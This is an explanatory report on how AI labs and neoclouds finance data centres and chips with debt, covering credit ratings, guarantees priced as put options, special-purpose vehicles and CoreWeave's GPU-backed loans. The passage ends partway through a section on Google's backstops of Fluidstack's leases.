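# How cloud-company guarantees and special-purpose vehicles let AI labs borrow at investment-grade rates

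## Why AI labs pay more to borrow, and how a guarantee changes the price

AI labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop frontier AI models, need data centres and chips that cost tens of billions of dollars. Since 2025 labs have financed a growing share of this equipment with debt that other companies owe. In a typical deal, a company created for the deal borrows from investors, buys the chips or builds the data centre, and rents it out for the lab's use. A larger company, often one that sells the lab chips or cloud services, promises to cover some of the payments if the party that owes them defaults. Google and the chip designer Broadcom have made the biggest such promises. Their backing lowers the interest rate towards what an established corporation pays, even though the rent still comes from a young company.

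The sums are large relative to the labs' revenue. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was then below $9 billion, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI. By May 2026 the annualised figure had passed $47 billion, but the commitments had grown too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and, from the company's amended prospectus, $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, though most of it falls due much later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) put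 the total at $900.9 billion through 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the same pace.

Such growth matters more to shareholders than to lenders. A lender receives only the agreed interest even if a lab's revenue triples, but may lose most of the loan if revenue collapses. Lenders therefore care mainly about bad years, and a lab about five years old has a short track record. According to Epoch AI, lenders have less evidence of how such a company would cope with changes in technology, competition or regulation, and would ordinarily ask for a higher return. Results can also change quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes a move from an operating profit of $974 million in one quarter to a loss of $567 million in the next.

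### Ratings and the investment-grade line

Credit rating agencies, the three largest of which are S&P, Moody's and Fitch, turn these judgements into letter grades. S&P and Fitch grade from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC to D, for default, with plus and minus signs marking finer steps called notches. Moody's writes Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on. The lowest investment-grade rating is BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's), and anything lower is called high yield, or junk. An agency can grade a company as a whole or one particular debt, and the two grades can differ, which makes the deals in this report possible. A grade is a forecast and may be wrong. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) says ratings are "not a guarantee that an investment will pay out".

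Many of the largest lenders buy little or no debt rated below investment grade, known as junk. Regulators generally make life insurers hold more capital against lower-rated bonds, so insurers need a noticeably higher yield to buy junk. Many pension funds have investment rules that limit or exclude it. A borrower rated one notch below investment grade therefore has fewer potential buyers for its debt than a borrower rated one notch higher, even though it may be only slightly more likely to default.

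In June 2026, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller agency, rated Anthropic BB+, one notch below investment grade. 许 reported the rating in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, citing documents that the *Financial Times* had obtained. KBRA had figures for revenue and adjusted operating income and the company's own forecast for the second quarter, but it did not have free cash flow, and it used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The grade therefore reflects limited information as well as the company's finances.

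Rao's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that bankers for both companies were pressing for investment-grade ratings. The investment firm Blackstone had expected Anthropic to get one, but by late October it was telling investors that the rating could be lower, according to EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026). In November Radar Digital found fund managers expecting BB, which is below investment grade. The best argument for a higher rating is the $112.4 billion of cash that Anthropic held at the end of June. In *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”*, 董 (2026) reports that Tony Trzcinka, a bond portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, thought Anthropic's current leverage supported investment grade. But he expected the agencies to weigh this against its enormous future obligations, short operating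 history and circular dealings with suppliers.

Anthropic's $15 billion bank credit line shows how a credit rating affects borrowing costs, even within investment grade. According to 董, the interest rate is 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark if the company earns an A rating and 1.25 points above it at BBB-. If Anthropic drew the whole line, the difference would come to $75 million a year.

### The price of credit risk

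The interest a borrower pays above the rate on government debt of the same maturity is its credit spread. The main ingredient is the loss that a lender should expect in an average year:

expected yearly loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × size of the loan

A hypothetical $1 billion loan that depends on a lab's payments might have a 5% chance of default each year, with lenders losing 60% of their money in a default. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.60 × $1 billion, or $30 million a year. A spread of 3 percentage points over government debt roughly covers that loss. The exact break-even spread is slightly higher because the lender collects full interest only if there is no default. If government debt pays 4% and lenders recover 40% of both principal and interest in a default, the break-even spread is 1.04 × 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or about 3.2 points.

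Lenders charge a premium on top of their expected losses because defaults come in clusters, usually when lenders are losing money elsewhere, and because a single large loan is hard to sell quickly. Assuming a premium of 1.5 percentage points, a $1 billion loan costs another $15 million a year, which brings the cost above the government rate to about $45 million. The premium depends on the lender as well as the borrower. Private credit funds typically charge 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than banks do for construction loans, according to the law firm White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*.

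If a stronger company guarantees the loan, and we assume for now that it is certain to pay, how much the guarantee changes the interest rate depends on its terms. For example, a promise to cover "half the debt" can mean at least three different things.

| Form of the promise | Guarantor pays after a default | Lenders lose after a default | Guarantor's expected yearly loss | Lenders' expected yearly loss |
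|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $600m | $0 | $30m |
| Full guarantee | $600m | $0 | $30m | $0 |
| Covers losses up to a cap of $500m | $500m | $100m | $25m | $5m |
| Covers half of every dollar lost | $300m | $300m | $15m | $15m |
| Covers only the senior half of the debt | $100m | $500m | $5m | $25m |

In the last row, the loan is split into two tranches, or slices, of $500 million each. The $400 million that lenders recover from the asset goes to the senior tranche first, so the guarantor adds only $100 million, while the junior lenders lose everything. All three partial guarantees could be described as backing "$500 million of debt", but the guarantor's expected cost differs by a factor of five between them.

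A guarantee's start date matters as much as its cap. Suppose the loan runs for five years, construction takes the first two, and a full guarantee begins only when the building is finished. The chance of a default during construction is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so the expected loss over those two years is $58.5 million, compared with about $136 million over all five. The guarantee therefore leaves lenders with 43% of the expected loss. This calculation uses the same default risk for every year, which understates the risk during construction.

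The guarantor can also default. If its chance of default is 0.1% a year and is independent of the lab's, the chance that both default in the same year is 0.005%, and the lenders' expected loss under a full guarantee is about $30,000. That independence is doubtful when both companies depend on the same demand for AI.

### A guarantee as a put option

A put option gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, however far the asset's value has fallen. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, treated a loan guarantee as exactly this. Write D for the debt owed when it falls due and V for the value that lenders can recover from the assets behind it. The guarantor pays

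max(0, D − V)

If the borrower owes $1 billion and the lenders recover $400 million from its assets, the guarantor pays the remaining $600 million. If the assets are worth more than the debt, the guarantor pays nothing. The lenders receive the smaller of the asset value V and the debt D from the assets and the rest from the guarantor, so they always get D in total.

A risky bond is worth the same as a risk-free bond minus the value of a guarantee against default, an identity that the Association of Corporate Treasurers (2003) set out when it argued for valuing guarantees more rigorously. Whoever buys a risky loan has in effect bought a safe one and guaranteed it, a point Lai and Gendron trace to work by Merton and Zvi Bodie. The spread is the lender's fee for providing that guarantee. When Google or Broadcom guarantees the debt, it takes over the role of guarantor from the lender.

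Option theory also gives the promise a value today. Let D now stand for today's value of the promised repayment, discounted at the risk-free rate, and V for today's value of the assets. For debt due in one payment after T years, with assets whose value has a yearly volatility of σ, the guarantee is worth

D × N(a + σ√T) − V × N(a), where a = (ln(D/V) − σ²T/2) ÷ (σ√T)

and N is the cumulative normal distribution. Put $1.25 billion of assets behind $1 billion of debt due in five years. At a volatility of 20% the guarantee is worth about $98 million; at 40%, about $275 million. The assets are worth the same today in both cases. Chips with an uncertain resale value are therefore expensive to stand behind, even when they look like ample collateral on the day of purchase.

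### Can the total cost fall?

The two expected losses add up to $30 million in every row of the table, so the guarantee changes who bears the loss but not its size. If the guarantor charges no fee, the loan is cheaper partly because the guarantor's shareholders bear a cost that used to be included in the interest rate. They may accept this because the guarantor benefits in other ways. A chip company earns a margin on every rack it sells, and Google received rights to buy shares in a data-centre developer in return for one of its backstops (guarantees with a cap, a start date or other conditions).

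Some of the saving can still be real, most clearly when the guarantor can use the seized asset. Lenders who repossess several thousand racks of specialised chips have to find a buyer, probably in a bad market. A company that designs those chips, or runs a cloud service on them, may already have another customer for them. If this raises the recovery from 40% to 80% of the loan, the expected loss falls from $30 million to $10 million, and no one else bears the $20 million difference.

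A supplier may also know more about the lab's prospects than an outside lender does, because it sees the lab's orders and how heavily the lab uses the equipment it has. Suppose the true chance of default is 3%, but lenders charge for 5% because they don't know this. The supplier can then take on the risk for an expected cost of $18 million, where lenders wanted $30 million. But the supplier also profits from selling chips to the lab, so it is not an impartial judge of the lab's prospects.

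A strong guarantor also lowers the premium, because insurers and pension funds can buy debt they would otherwise have passed over, and a larger pool of buyers will accept a lower return. In the invented example, cutting the premium from 1.5 points to 0.5 saves $10 million a year, even though the chance of default stays the same. Epoch AI attributes the lower cost of supplier-backed debt to this larger pool of buyers and to the guarantors' longer histories and more varied income. The size of the saving is hard to establish because guaranteed debt usually has other advantages, such as being first in line for repayment.

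The drawback of a full guarantee is that lenders have little reason to study the lab. Leaving part of the debt unguaranteed gives at least some of them a reason to do so.

### How a special-purpose vehicle works

A guarantor wants to know exactly what it is guaranteeing, and lenders want first claim on the asset. Both get what they want more easily if the asset, the contracts and the debt sit in a company that does nothing else. This is a special-purpose vehicle, or SPV. Toll roads and power plants have relied on such companies for decades, under the name of project finance. For a lab's chips the sequence runs roughly as follows:

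1. A sponsor, such as an investment fund or a data-centre developer, sets up the vehicle and puts in some equity. The lab need not own any of it.
2. The lab signs a lease with the vehicle for a fixed number of years.
3. The vehicle borrows from investors, who lend against that lease and take the chips as collateral. Any guarantor signs its promise at this point.
4. The vehicle buys the chips, often in stages, and the lab begins to pay rent.
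5. The rent goes into accounts that the lenders control, and the vehicle pays it out in a fixed order, known as a waterfall.

Under the waterfall, the vehicle pays operating costs first, then interest and principal on the senior debt, then any top-up of the cash reserves, then the junior debt. The owners get what is left. Suppose the rent is $280 million a year and operating costs are $20 million, which leaves $260 million. If the vehicle owes its senior lenders $200 million a year and its junior lenders $35 million, and the reserves are full, the owners get $25 million. If the rent drops by a fifth, to $224 million, the senior lenders still get their full $200 million, the junior lenders get $4 million, and the owners get nothing.

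The rating depends heavily on the ratio of available cash to debt payments, which for the senior debt here is 260 ÷ 200, or 1.3. S&P Global Ratings' *General Project Finance Rating Methodology* (2022) requires a ratio of at least 1.30 for a project of medium business risk to get a preliminary grade in the BBB range, and 1.10 for the steadiest projects.

Separation protects lenders from the sponsor's troubles. Without it, a sponsor in difficulty might pull a healthy vehicle into bankruptcy with it, and the sponsor's other creditors might claim the chips. S&P looks for several barriers. One is an anti-filing mechanism, such as an independent shareholder whose vote the vehicle needs before it can file for bankruptcy. Others are limits on mergers and on changes to the founding documents, separate books and bank accounts, and a ban on guaranteeing anyone else's debts. The agency also checks that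 a default by the sponsor would not automatically put the vehicle's debt in default. If all the barriers are in place, the sponsor's weakness does not limit the vehicle's rating. With weaker barriers, the vehicle can be rated at most three notches above its sponsor, and with almost none, it can be rated no higher than the sponsor.

None of this protects lenders if the tenant stops paying. American law generally lets a bankrupt company reject a lease, leaving the landlord with a claim for damages. When a contract passes all operating and market risk to a single customer, S&P does not analyse the project's operations separately and caps its assessment of the project at the customer's own creditworthiness. Even a perfectly structured vehicle is therefore still roughly a BB+ credit if its only tenant is a BB+ lab.

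### Three ways to support the debt

A lab can borrow at a lower rate if a company with stronger credit backs its payments. Under a *payment guarantee*, that company, the guarantor, pays if the tenant or borrower does not. Some contracts add a step-in right, which lets the guarantor take over the lease or the equipment and use it. *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, advises investors to ask whether the guarantee is unconditional and whether it still applies if construction is delayed or the tenant defaults.

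A *residual value guarantee* covers the case where a tenant pays its rent in full and on time for some years and then leaves, when the building may be worth much less than the remaining debt. If the building's market value at that point is below an agreed threshold, the guarantor pays the difference. For example, if the threshold is $700 million and the building would sell for $450 million, the guarantor owes $250 million. This is Merton's put option again, with the threshold in place of the debt, but an ordinary business decision can trigger it without any default.

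An *offtake contract*, such as the lease in the SPV example, is a long-term commitment to buy or rent capacity. Its payments are the project's normal income, which the vehicle uses to service its debt every month, whereas a guarantor pays only if another party defaults. How well the contract supports the debt depends on the customer's credit and the exit clauses. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) starts by asking who is paying the rent, and warns that many projects depend on a single tenant. If that tenant is a neocloud (a smaller company that rents out AI computing capacity) with a junk rating, the paper suggests relying on either a guarantee from a parent or a large cloud company, or confidence that someone else would rent the building.

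Deals often combine these forms. A lab's offtake contract may supply the cash, for example, while a cloud company's payment guarantee stands behind it.

### Borrowing a rating

If a guarantee is strong enough, the debt it covers can take the guarantor's rating instead of its own. Under S&P's project finance rules, the debt gets the higher of the project's rating and the guarantor's. A BB+ project with an AA guarantor can issue AA debt, while the lab that pays the rent remains BB+. Moody's describes a similar rule for bonds covered by a financial guarantor, provided the guarantor is itself investment grade. If the guarantor's rating falls, the debt's rating normally falls with it, but not below the rating the project would have on its own.

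The agencies are strict about which guarantees qualify. S&P requires an unconditional and irrevocable guarantee of full and timely payment of interest and principal. "Unconditional" means that the guarantor cannot refuse to pay because the chips arrived late or because it has a dispute with the lab. "Irrevocable" means that it cannot cancel the guarantee. Timeliness matters because a missed payment puts a bond in default, even if the money arrives later. India Ratings' *Parent and Subsidiary Rating Linkage* (2025) separates guarantees that lenders can call on or before the due date from those they can call only after a default. Debt with the first kind mostly receives the guarantor's rating. S&P Global (China) Ratings, in its *General Considerations On Rating Modifiers And Relative Ranking*, also checks who is entitled to the money. Where several guarantors each cover a share of the debt,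 it typically bases the rating on the weakest one, since one missing share is enough for a default.

Partial guarantees work poorly under rules like these, because an instalment still counts as missed if the guarantor pays only half of it. One solution is to split the debt into tranches and guarantee only one of them. Broadcom's support for a chip-buying vehicle in 2026, for example, covers the senior notes but not the junior ones.

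Construction delays are harder for a guarantee to cover. Cleary Gottlieb points out that if a data centre misses its deadline or overruns its budget, the lease may never take effect, and neither may the backstop attached to it. S&P grades construction and operation separately and uses the lower of the two, so a project graded BB+ for construction and BBB- for operation is rated BB+ until the building is finished. A backstop that begins with the lease can raise only the operation grade. Bonds sold to pay for construction may therefore start out rated below investment grade, even when a financially strong cloud company has agreed to guarantee the rent.

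## Loans secured on a cloud company's contract, 2023 to 2026

Neoclouds were borrowing on stronger companies' credit before any large cloud company guaranteed a lab's payments. A neocloud would sign a multi-year contract with a customer such as Microsoft, buy the chips to serve it, and pledge both the chips and the contract to its lenders. The customer agreed only to pay for computing capacity and made no promise to the lenders, who relied on those payments to get their money back.

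CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner that now rents out AI chips, has arranged eight such loans since 2023. Their terms show how much a borrower with weak credit benefits from having a customer with strong credit.

### CoreWeave's first loans against chips

In July 2023 a CoreWeave subsidiary agreed to borrow up to $2.3 billion through a delayed-draw term loan, which lets the borrower take the money in stages as it buys equipment. The lenders took all the subsidiary's shares and substantially all its assets as collateral. The main assets were graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. CoreWeave also guaranteed the debt. From May 2024 the interest rate was 9.62 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for overnight loans secured by US government debt. The total rate averaged 14.1% at the end of that year. The subsidiary repays principal every quarter, with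 a larger final payment due in March 2028.

A second CoreWeave subsidiary arranged a loan of up to $7.6 billion in May 2024. Quarterly repayments began in October 2025, and the last payment is due five years after each draw. CoreWeave paid 6 percentage points over SOFR on money borrowed to serve certain named investment-grade customers, 6.5 points for other investment-grade customers and 13 points for customers below investment grade. The loan could finance 90% of the equipment's cost for an investment-grade customer but only 60% for a weaker one, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026).

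Suppose CoreWeave buys $100 million of servers when SOFR is 4.5%. If the servers are for an investment-grade customer, it can borrow $90 million at 6.5 points over SOFR, or 11%, and pays $9.9 million in interest in the first year. If the customer is junk-rated, it can borrow only two-thirds as much, $60 million, yet pays $10.5 million in interest. It also has to put in $40 million of its own money instead of $10 million. The customer accounts for the whole difference, because the borrower, the parent's guarantee and the chips are the same in both cases.

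Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue of $1.92 billion, and a second company for another 15%, as Fortune (2025) reported from the filing for CoreWeave's stock-market listing. CoreWeave listed its dependence on so few customers among its risks, and shareholders would normally consider it a weakness. But it could reassure a lender, because Microsoft was far more likely than a collection of start-ups to pay its bills for five years.

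The repayment rules tie the 2024 loan to the contracts behind it. Each quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors, the subsidiary must repay enough to keep the cash still due under the contracts at no less than 1.4 times the remaining payments of interest and principal. If customers still owe $1.4 billion, the remaining debt payments can total at most $1 billion, and that limit falls to $500 million once customers owe $700 million. A second test limits the loan to a share of the chips' depreciated cost, and the subsidiary must make whichever repayment is larger. These rules protect lenders if the chips lose value, because most of the debt should be repaid by the time the customer is free to leave. Cleary Gottlieb puts the average life of an AI chip at around seven years but notes that some estimates are as low as three.

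### From junk to investment grade

Interest rates on these loans fell sharply in 2025, even for contracts with weaker customers. In July, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for OpenAI, at 4 percentage points over SOFR (CoreWeave, 2025). In May 2024, the margin when the customer was below investment grade had been 13 points. An improvement in OpenAI's credit is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Lenders had also seen CoreWeave deliver and get paid, and more of them wanted to make such loans.

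The first investment-grade loan came in March 2026. A new CoreWeave subsidiary arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion, backed by Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Moody's rated the loan A3, three notches above the lowest investment-grade rating, and the smaller agency DBRS rated it A (low). CoreWeave reported a rate of 2.25 percentage points over SOFR on the floating-rate part and about 5.9% on the fixed-rate part. Insurers were among the lenders.

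The three largest credit rating agencies all rate CoreWeave as junk, but the March loan does not depend on its guarantee. Under the terms in CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the parent is liable only for specified "bad acts", which typically cover fraud and similar misconduct. If Meta stopped paying for a legitimate reason, the lenders could seize the subsidiary's assets but could not claim the missing money from CoreWeave. The loan with the least support from CoreWeave received a better rating than the company's own debt because the rating depended mainly on Meta.

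The lenders also required the subsidiary to repay principal monthly, starting no later than mid-2027, and to keep a cash reserve that covers about three months of debt payments and operating expenses. After the drawing period, its available cash must be at least 1.15 times its debt payments. At that minimum, cash could fall by 13% and still cover the payments. CoreWeave also has to fix the interest rate on at least 95% of the floating-rate borrowing, so that a rise in SOFR doesn't use up this margin (CoreWeave, 2026).

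| Date | Borrower | Maximum loan | Customers behind the loan | Points over SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | CoreWeave | $7.6bn | Investment grade | 6.00–6.50 |
| May 2024 | CoreWeave | same loan | Below investment grade | 13.00 |
| July 2025 | CoreWeave | $2.6bn | OpenAI | 4.00 |
| 2025 | CoreWeave | $3.0bn | Reportedly Microsoft and OpenAI | 4.25 |
| March 2026 | CoreWeave | $8.5bn | Meta | 2.25 |
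| May 2026 | CoreWeave | $3.1bn | Two below investment grade | 4.50 |
| August 2026 | CoreWeave | $2.6bn | Mixed, on shorter contracts | 5.50 |
| 2026 | Lambda | $0.9bn | One investment grade | 3.00 |
| December 2026 | CoreWeave | $4.35bn | Meta | 3.00 |

Comparing 2023 with 2026 exaggerates how much a strong contract lowers the interest rate, because borrowing had become cheaper across the whole market. The March and May 2026 loans are a better comparison. In May, CoreWeave borrowed $3.1 billion against contracts with two customers rated below investment grade. It paid 4.5 points over SOFR, 2.25 points more than on the Meta loan in March, even though it guaranteed the May loan. The difference amounts to $22.5 million a year for each $1 billion borrowed. In 2024, the difference between loans backed by strong and weak customers had been at least 6.5 points. A strong contract still lowered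 the rate in 2026, but by much less, because lenders had become more willing to finance the weaker customers.

CoreWeave's ordinary debt was more expensive than either loan. Two weeks after the March deal, CoreWeave (2026) began paying 9.75% on new unsecured notes, almost 4 percentage points more than the fixed rate on the Meta loan. The rate was higher partly because noteholders have no direct claim on particular chips as collateral.

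Lambda, a privately owned neocloud, obtained a $926 million investment-grade loan later in 2026. Moody's rated the loan Baa2, one notch above the investment-grade minimum, based on a contract with an unnamed investment-grade customer. Pulse 2.0's *Lambda Secures $926 Million GPU Term Loan With Baa2 Investment-Grade Rating* (2026) gives the interest rate as 3 percentage points over SOFR and the price lenders paid as 99.5 cents per dollar of debt. Lambda must repay all the principal in instalments by the end of December 2030, so it does not need to refinance a large final payment and the lenders do not need to estimate the resale value of four-year-old GPUs.

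Lenders did have to make that guess on CoreWeave's August 2026 loan, because it lasts about five years and the customers' contracts average only three. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), the customers reportedly include Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading. CoreWeave first offered investors 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points over SOFR but had to pay 5.5. Moody's rated the loan Ba2 and Fitch rated it BB+, both below investment grade, and lenders required cash of at least 1.35 times debt payments.

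Shorter contracts can still bring in about as much revenue as longer ones. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026), the company was charging more than $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity on short contracts, against $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years. Three years at $40 million would bring in $120 million per megawatt, compared with $125 million for five years at $25 million. Lenders still worried about the last two years of the loan, when CoreWeave would have to find new customers at unknown prices.

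By December the cost of borrowing against Meta's contracts had risen too. CoreWeave raised $4.35 billion through a six-year loan at 3 percentage points over SOFR, and investors paid 98.75 cents on the dollar, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款* (2026). If lenders are repaid after three years on average, that discount adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to their return. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders, but the spread was still 0.75 percentage points wider than in March.

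Shortly before the sale, CoreWeave expected the loan to yield 7% to 7.5%. Cape Fear Advisors compares this with 5.85% on Meta's own five-year notes and 17.9% on CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031. Lenders were therefore treating the loan as much closer to Meta debt than to CoreWeave debt, though they charged 1.15 to 1.65 percentage points more than the yield on Meta's notes. Part of that premium is for holding a loan that is harder to sell than a Meta bond. If all of it were for the risk that CoreWeave might fail to deliver, and lenders would lose 60% if CoreWeave failed, the premium would cover a roughly 2% to 3% chance of failure each year.

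### Oracle's leases for OpenAI

OpenAI benefits from a version of this method in which a much larger company, Oracle, leases the data centres. Oracle is one of the hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data-centre companies). It rents the buildings from developers, fills them with chips and sells the computing capacity to OpenAI. The developer's special-purpose vehicle borrows the money for the building and repays it out of Oracle's rent.

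Oracle still owes the rent if OpenAI stops paying Oracle. Oracle therefore takes on OpenAI's credit risk without signing a guarantee, and an OpenAI default matters to the lenders only to the extent that it would damage Oracle. Under S&P's rule for projects with a single customer, Oracle's creditworthiness, rather than OpenAI's, then caps the rating.

A lease like this can support a lot of debt. Cleary Gottlieb notes that hyperscalers often sign triple-net leases, in which the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so the landlord spends less of the rent on costs. The Information reports that some privately placed bonds backed by a tenant's payments have covered 90% to 95% of a project's cost, compared with 60% to 80% for a typical project loan. With such bonds, the developer of a $10 billion campus would need $0.5 billion to $1 billion of its own money instead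 of $2 billion to $4 billion.

According to *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025), lenders examine the tenant's credit, the developer's record, who bears each cost, and when the tenant may terminate the lease before they finance a hyperscale data center. They usually expect a construction contract with a guaranteed maximum price, because a tenant's excellent credit does little to protect them if the developer runs out of money halfway through construction.

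A possible delay at Oracle's Jupiter campus in New Mexico could affect the $18 billion of loans behind it. The developer is STACK Infrastructure, which belongs to the investment firm Blue Owl. In September 2026, according to press reports cited by Cape Fear Advisors, Oracle sent STACK a force majeure notice, which invokes events outside a party's control. Oracle was seeking to defer its payments if the campus missed its 2028 date. Oracle said such notices do not by themselves establish a delay.

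Investors were quoting the $18 billion of Jupiter loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. A buyer at 90 cents who was repaid in full after four years would earn roughly 3 percentage points a year more than the original lenders. New lenders to a similar project could reasonably ask for some of that extra return, although other worries about Oracle and AI spending may also have lowered the price.

### A rent that starts on a fixed date

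In many leases, rent starts only when the building is ready, but the developer owes interest as soon as it draws the loan. Developers usually borrow enough extra to pay interest until the planned opening. If the building opens late, that money can run out.

A vehicle with $10 billion of debt at 7%, for example, owes about $58 million of interest a month. If rent starts on completion and the building opens six months late, the vehicle needs another $350 million from its reserves or its owners. The rent covers the interest during the delay if the tenant has agreed to pay from a fixed date, whether or not the building is finished. The tenant then bears the risk of delay, even though the developer controls the construction.

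Oracle accepted a fixed date for its Michigan data centre, and the deal received the highest score Fitch had given in this sector, according to Deep News' *Credit Ratings for AI Data Center Bonds Show Stark Divergence*. Oracle was financially the weakest of the five largest hyperscalers, and the cost of insuring its debt against default was rising quickly. Other projects with stronger companies behind them received lower scores. Fitch's Anubhav Arora said investors were looking at the parent company's name and overlooking that "rent doesn't start until the project is complete".

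A fixed start date for payments lets the lender rely on the tenant's credit during construction, a phase that can otherwise hold down a project's rating. The lender then depends on Oracle's ability to pay for a building it may not be able to use, and on how strictly the lease limits exceptions. Oracle's attempt to defer payments at Jupiter shows that a force majeure clause can matter as much as the date.

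Stronger terms have not yet made borrowing much cheaper. Deep News found that most of these projects were paying similar rates despite large differences in their leases. Goldman Sachs analysts expected the rates to differ more as investors looked more closely at the details. Until then, a developer that negotiates a fixed date gets a better rating and an easier sale, but perhaps only a small reduction in interest.

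### Google's contract with SpaceX

A lab's owner can also sell computing capacity. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. In June 2026, SpaceX disclosed that Google had agreed to pay it about $920 million a month for computing capacity from October 2026 to June 2029, as 智通财经's *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026) reported. The 33 monthly payments total about $30.4 billion.

A lender would start from a lower figure, because most of the money arrives in later years and SpaceX has to pay for power and staff. Discounted at 7% a year, the payments are worth about $27.5 billion at the start of the contract. If operating costs take 20% of each payment, $736 million a month remains for debt service. The largest loan that the contract could repay in full by June 2029 is then

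loan = (monthly cash ÷ required coverage) × value today of $1 a month for 33 months

At 7% the last term is about 29.9. With the 1.15 coverage that lenders required on CoreWeave's March loan, SpaceX could pay $640 million a month, enough for a loan of about $19.2 billion. With the 1.4 coverage on CoreWeave's 2024 loan, the loan falls to about $15.7 billion. Both figures depend on Google being unable to leave the contract early and SpaceX delivering everything it has promised.

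The cost of the equipment also limits the size of the loan. If the servers Google will use cost $15 billion and the lender finances at most 90% of that, the loan cannot exceed $13.5 billion, however much Google has agreed to pay. The lender needs a claim on the chips as well, but SpaceX leases some of its GPUs from companies that financed their purchase, and a new lender could not take those as collateral without the owner's agreement.

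Termination rights could reduce the amount much further. If Google could cancel at any time on 90 days' notice, a cautious lender would count on only three more payments, or about $2.8 billion before costs. The lender might still lend more against the chips or on SpaceX's promise to repay, but it would no longer be lending mainly on Google's credit. A lender would also give little value to income after June 2029, because Google has no obligation to renew and the chips will be almost three years older by then.

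In return for this borrowing power, SpaceX gives Google a claim, for the length of the contract, on computing capacity that xAI might otherwise use.

### What a contract leaves uncovered

Unlike an unconditional guarantor, a customer usually has to pay only for what it receives. CoreWeave says 98% of its revenue comes from take-or-pay contracts, which oblige customers to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. But as Cape Fear Advisors points out, that obligation covers only capacity CoreWeave has made available. If a fire closes a data centre, the customer can refuse, without defaulting, to pay for servers it cannot reach.

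Customers may also be able to cancel orders. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave lets OpenAI end an order after a force majeure delay of 30 days and recover prepaid fees for undelivered services. Meta's agreement also provides for refunds after a long enough delay. CoreWeave may already have spent the money on chips by then, so the refund would add to the debts of a company with few spare resources. Prepayments also reduce the lenders' security because they leave less for the customer to pay while the loan is being repaid.

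Lenders try to close some of these gaps in the loan agreement. In several of CoreWeave's loans, a serious breach of the customer contract triggers a "cash trap", which keeps the vehicle's cash with the lenders instead of letting it flow to the parent. In the March 2026 loan, the parent's bankruptcy also triggers one. A loan that CoreWeave renegotiated in 2025 stops it from reducing repayments without the lenders' consent if a customer shortens or cuts its contract, so CoreWeave has to find the missing money elsewhere.

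These clauses control incoming payments, but they don't require a customer to pay for a service that has stopped. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, the subsidiary would still own the chips that serve Meta, but the lenders would need to keep CoreWeave's staff and data centres working or find another operator before Meta used its right to leave the contract. They would not need to do this if Meta had guaranteed the loan itself.

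SpaceX made a stronger promise in one of its own leases. It rents GPUs from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo, and each quarter it pays one-twentieth of the GPUs' financed cost plus interest. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX has to pay even if the equipment fails. For the lender, this is close to a payment guarantee, although SpaceX pays as the tenant rather than as a backup for someone else.

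A contract lets Meta buy computing capacity from CoreWeave without promising to repay CoreWeave's debts. Lenders still have reason to examine whether CoreWeave can build and run the data centre.

Most labs can make little use of this route because they buy computing capacity and have no large customer's contract to pledge. A lab can get access to cheaper debt if a company such as Oracle buys or leases the capacity first and resells it. When a neocloud leases the building and sells directly to the lab, every payment in the chain comes from a company with weak or untested credit.

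## Google's backstops of Fluidstack's leases, August 2025 to mid-2026

Fluidstack, a neocloud with no credit rating, supplies Anthropic with data-centre space that it rents from other companies. Several of its landlords were bitcoin miners, so lenders would have had to rely on a miner to finish the building and on Fluidstack, a start-up, to pay the rent for ten years or more. Google agreed to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack defaulted, first at one campus in August 2025 and later at four more.

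The miners had sites that Fluidstack could not easily find elsewhere. Epoch AI points out that empty land is no substitute for a site that already has a large power connection, permits and a construction team. No single miner had enough of these sites, so Fluidstack worked with several developers at once. Google gains when Anthropic uses more Google-designed chips, which need buildings to house them.

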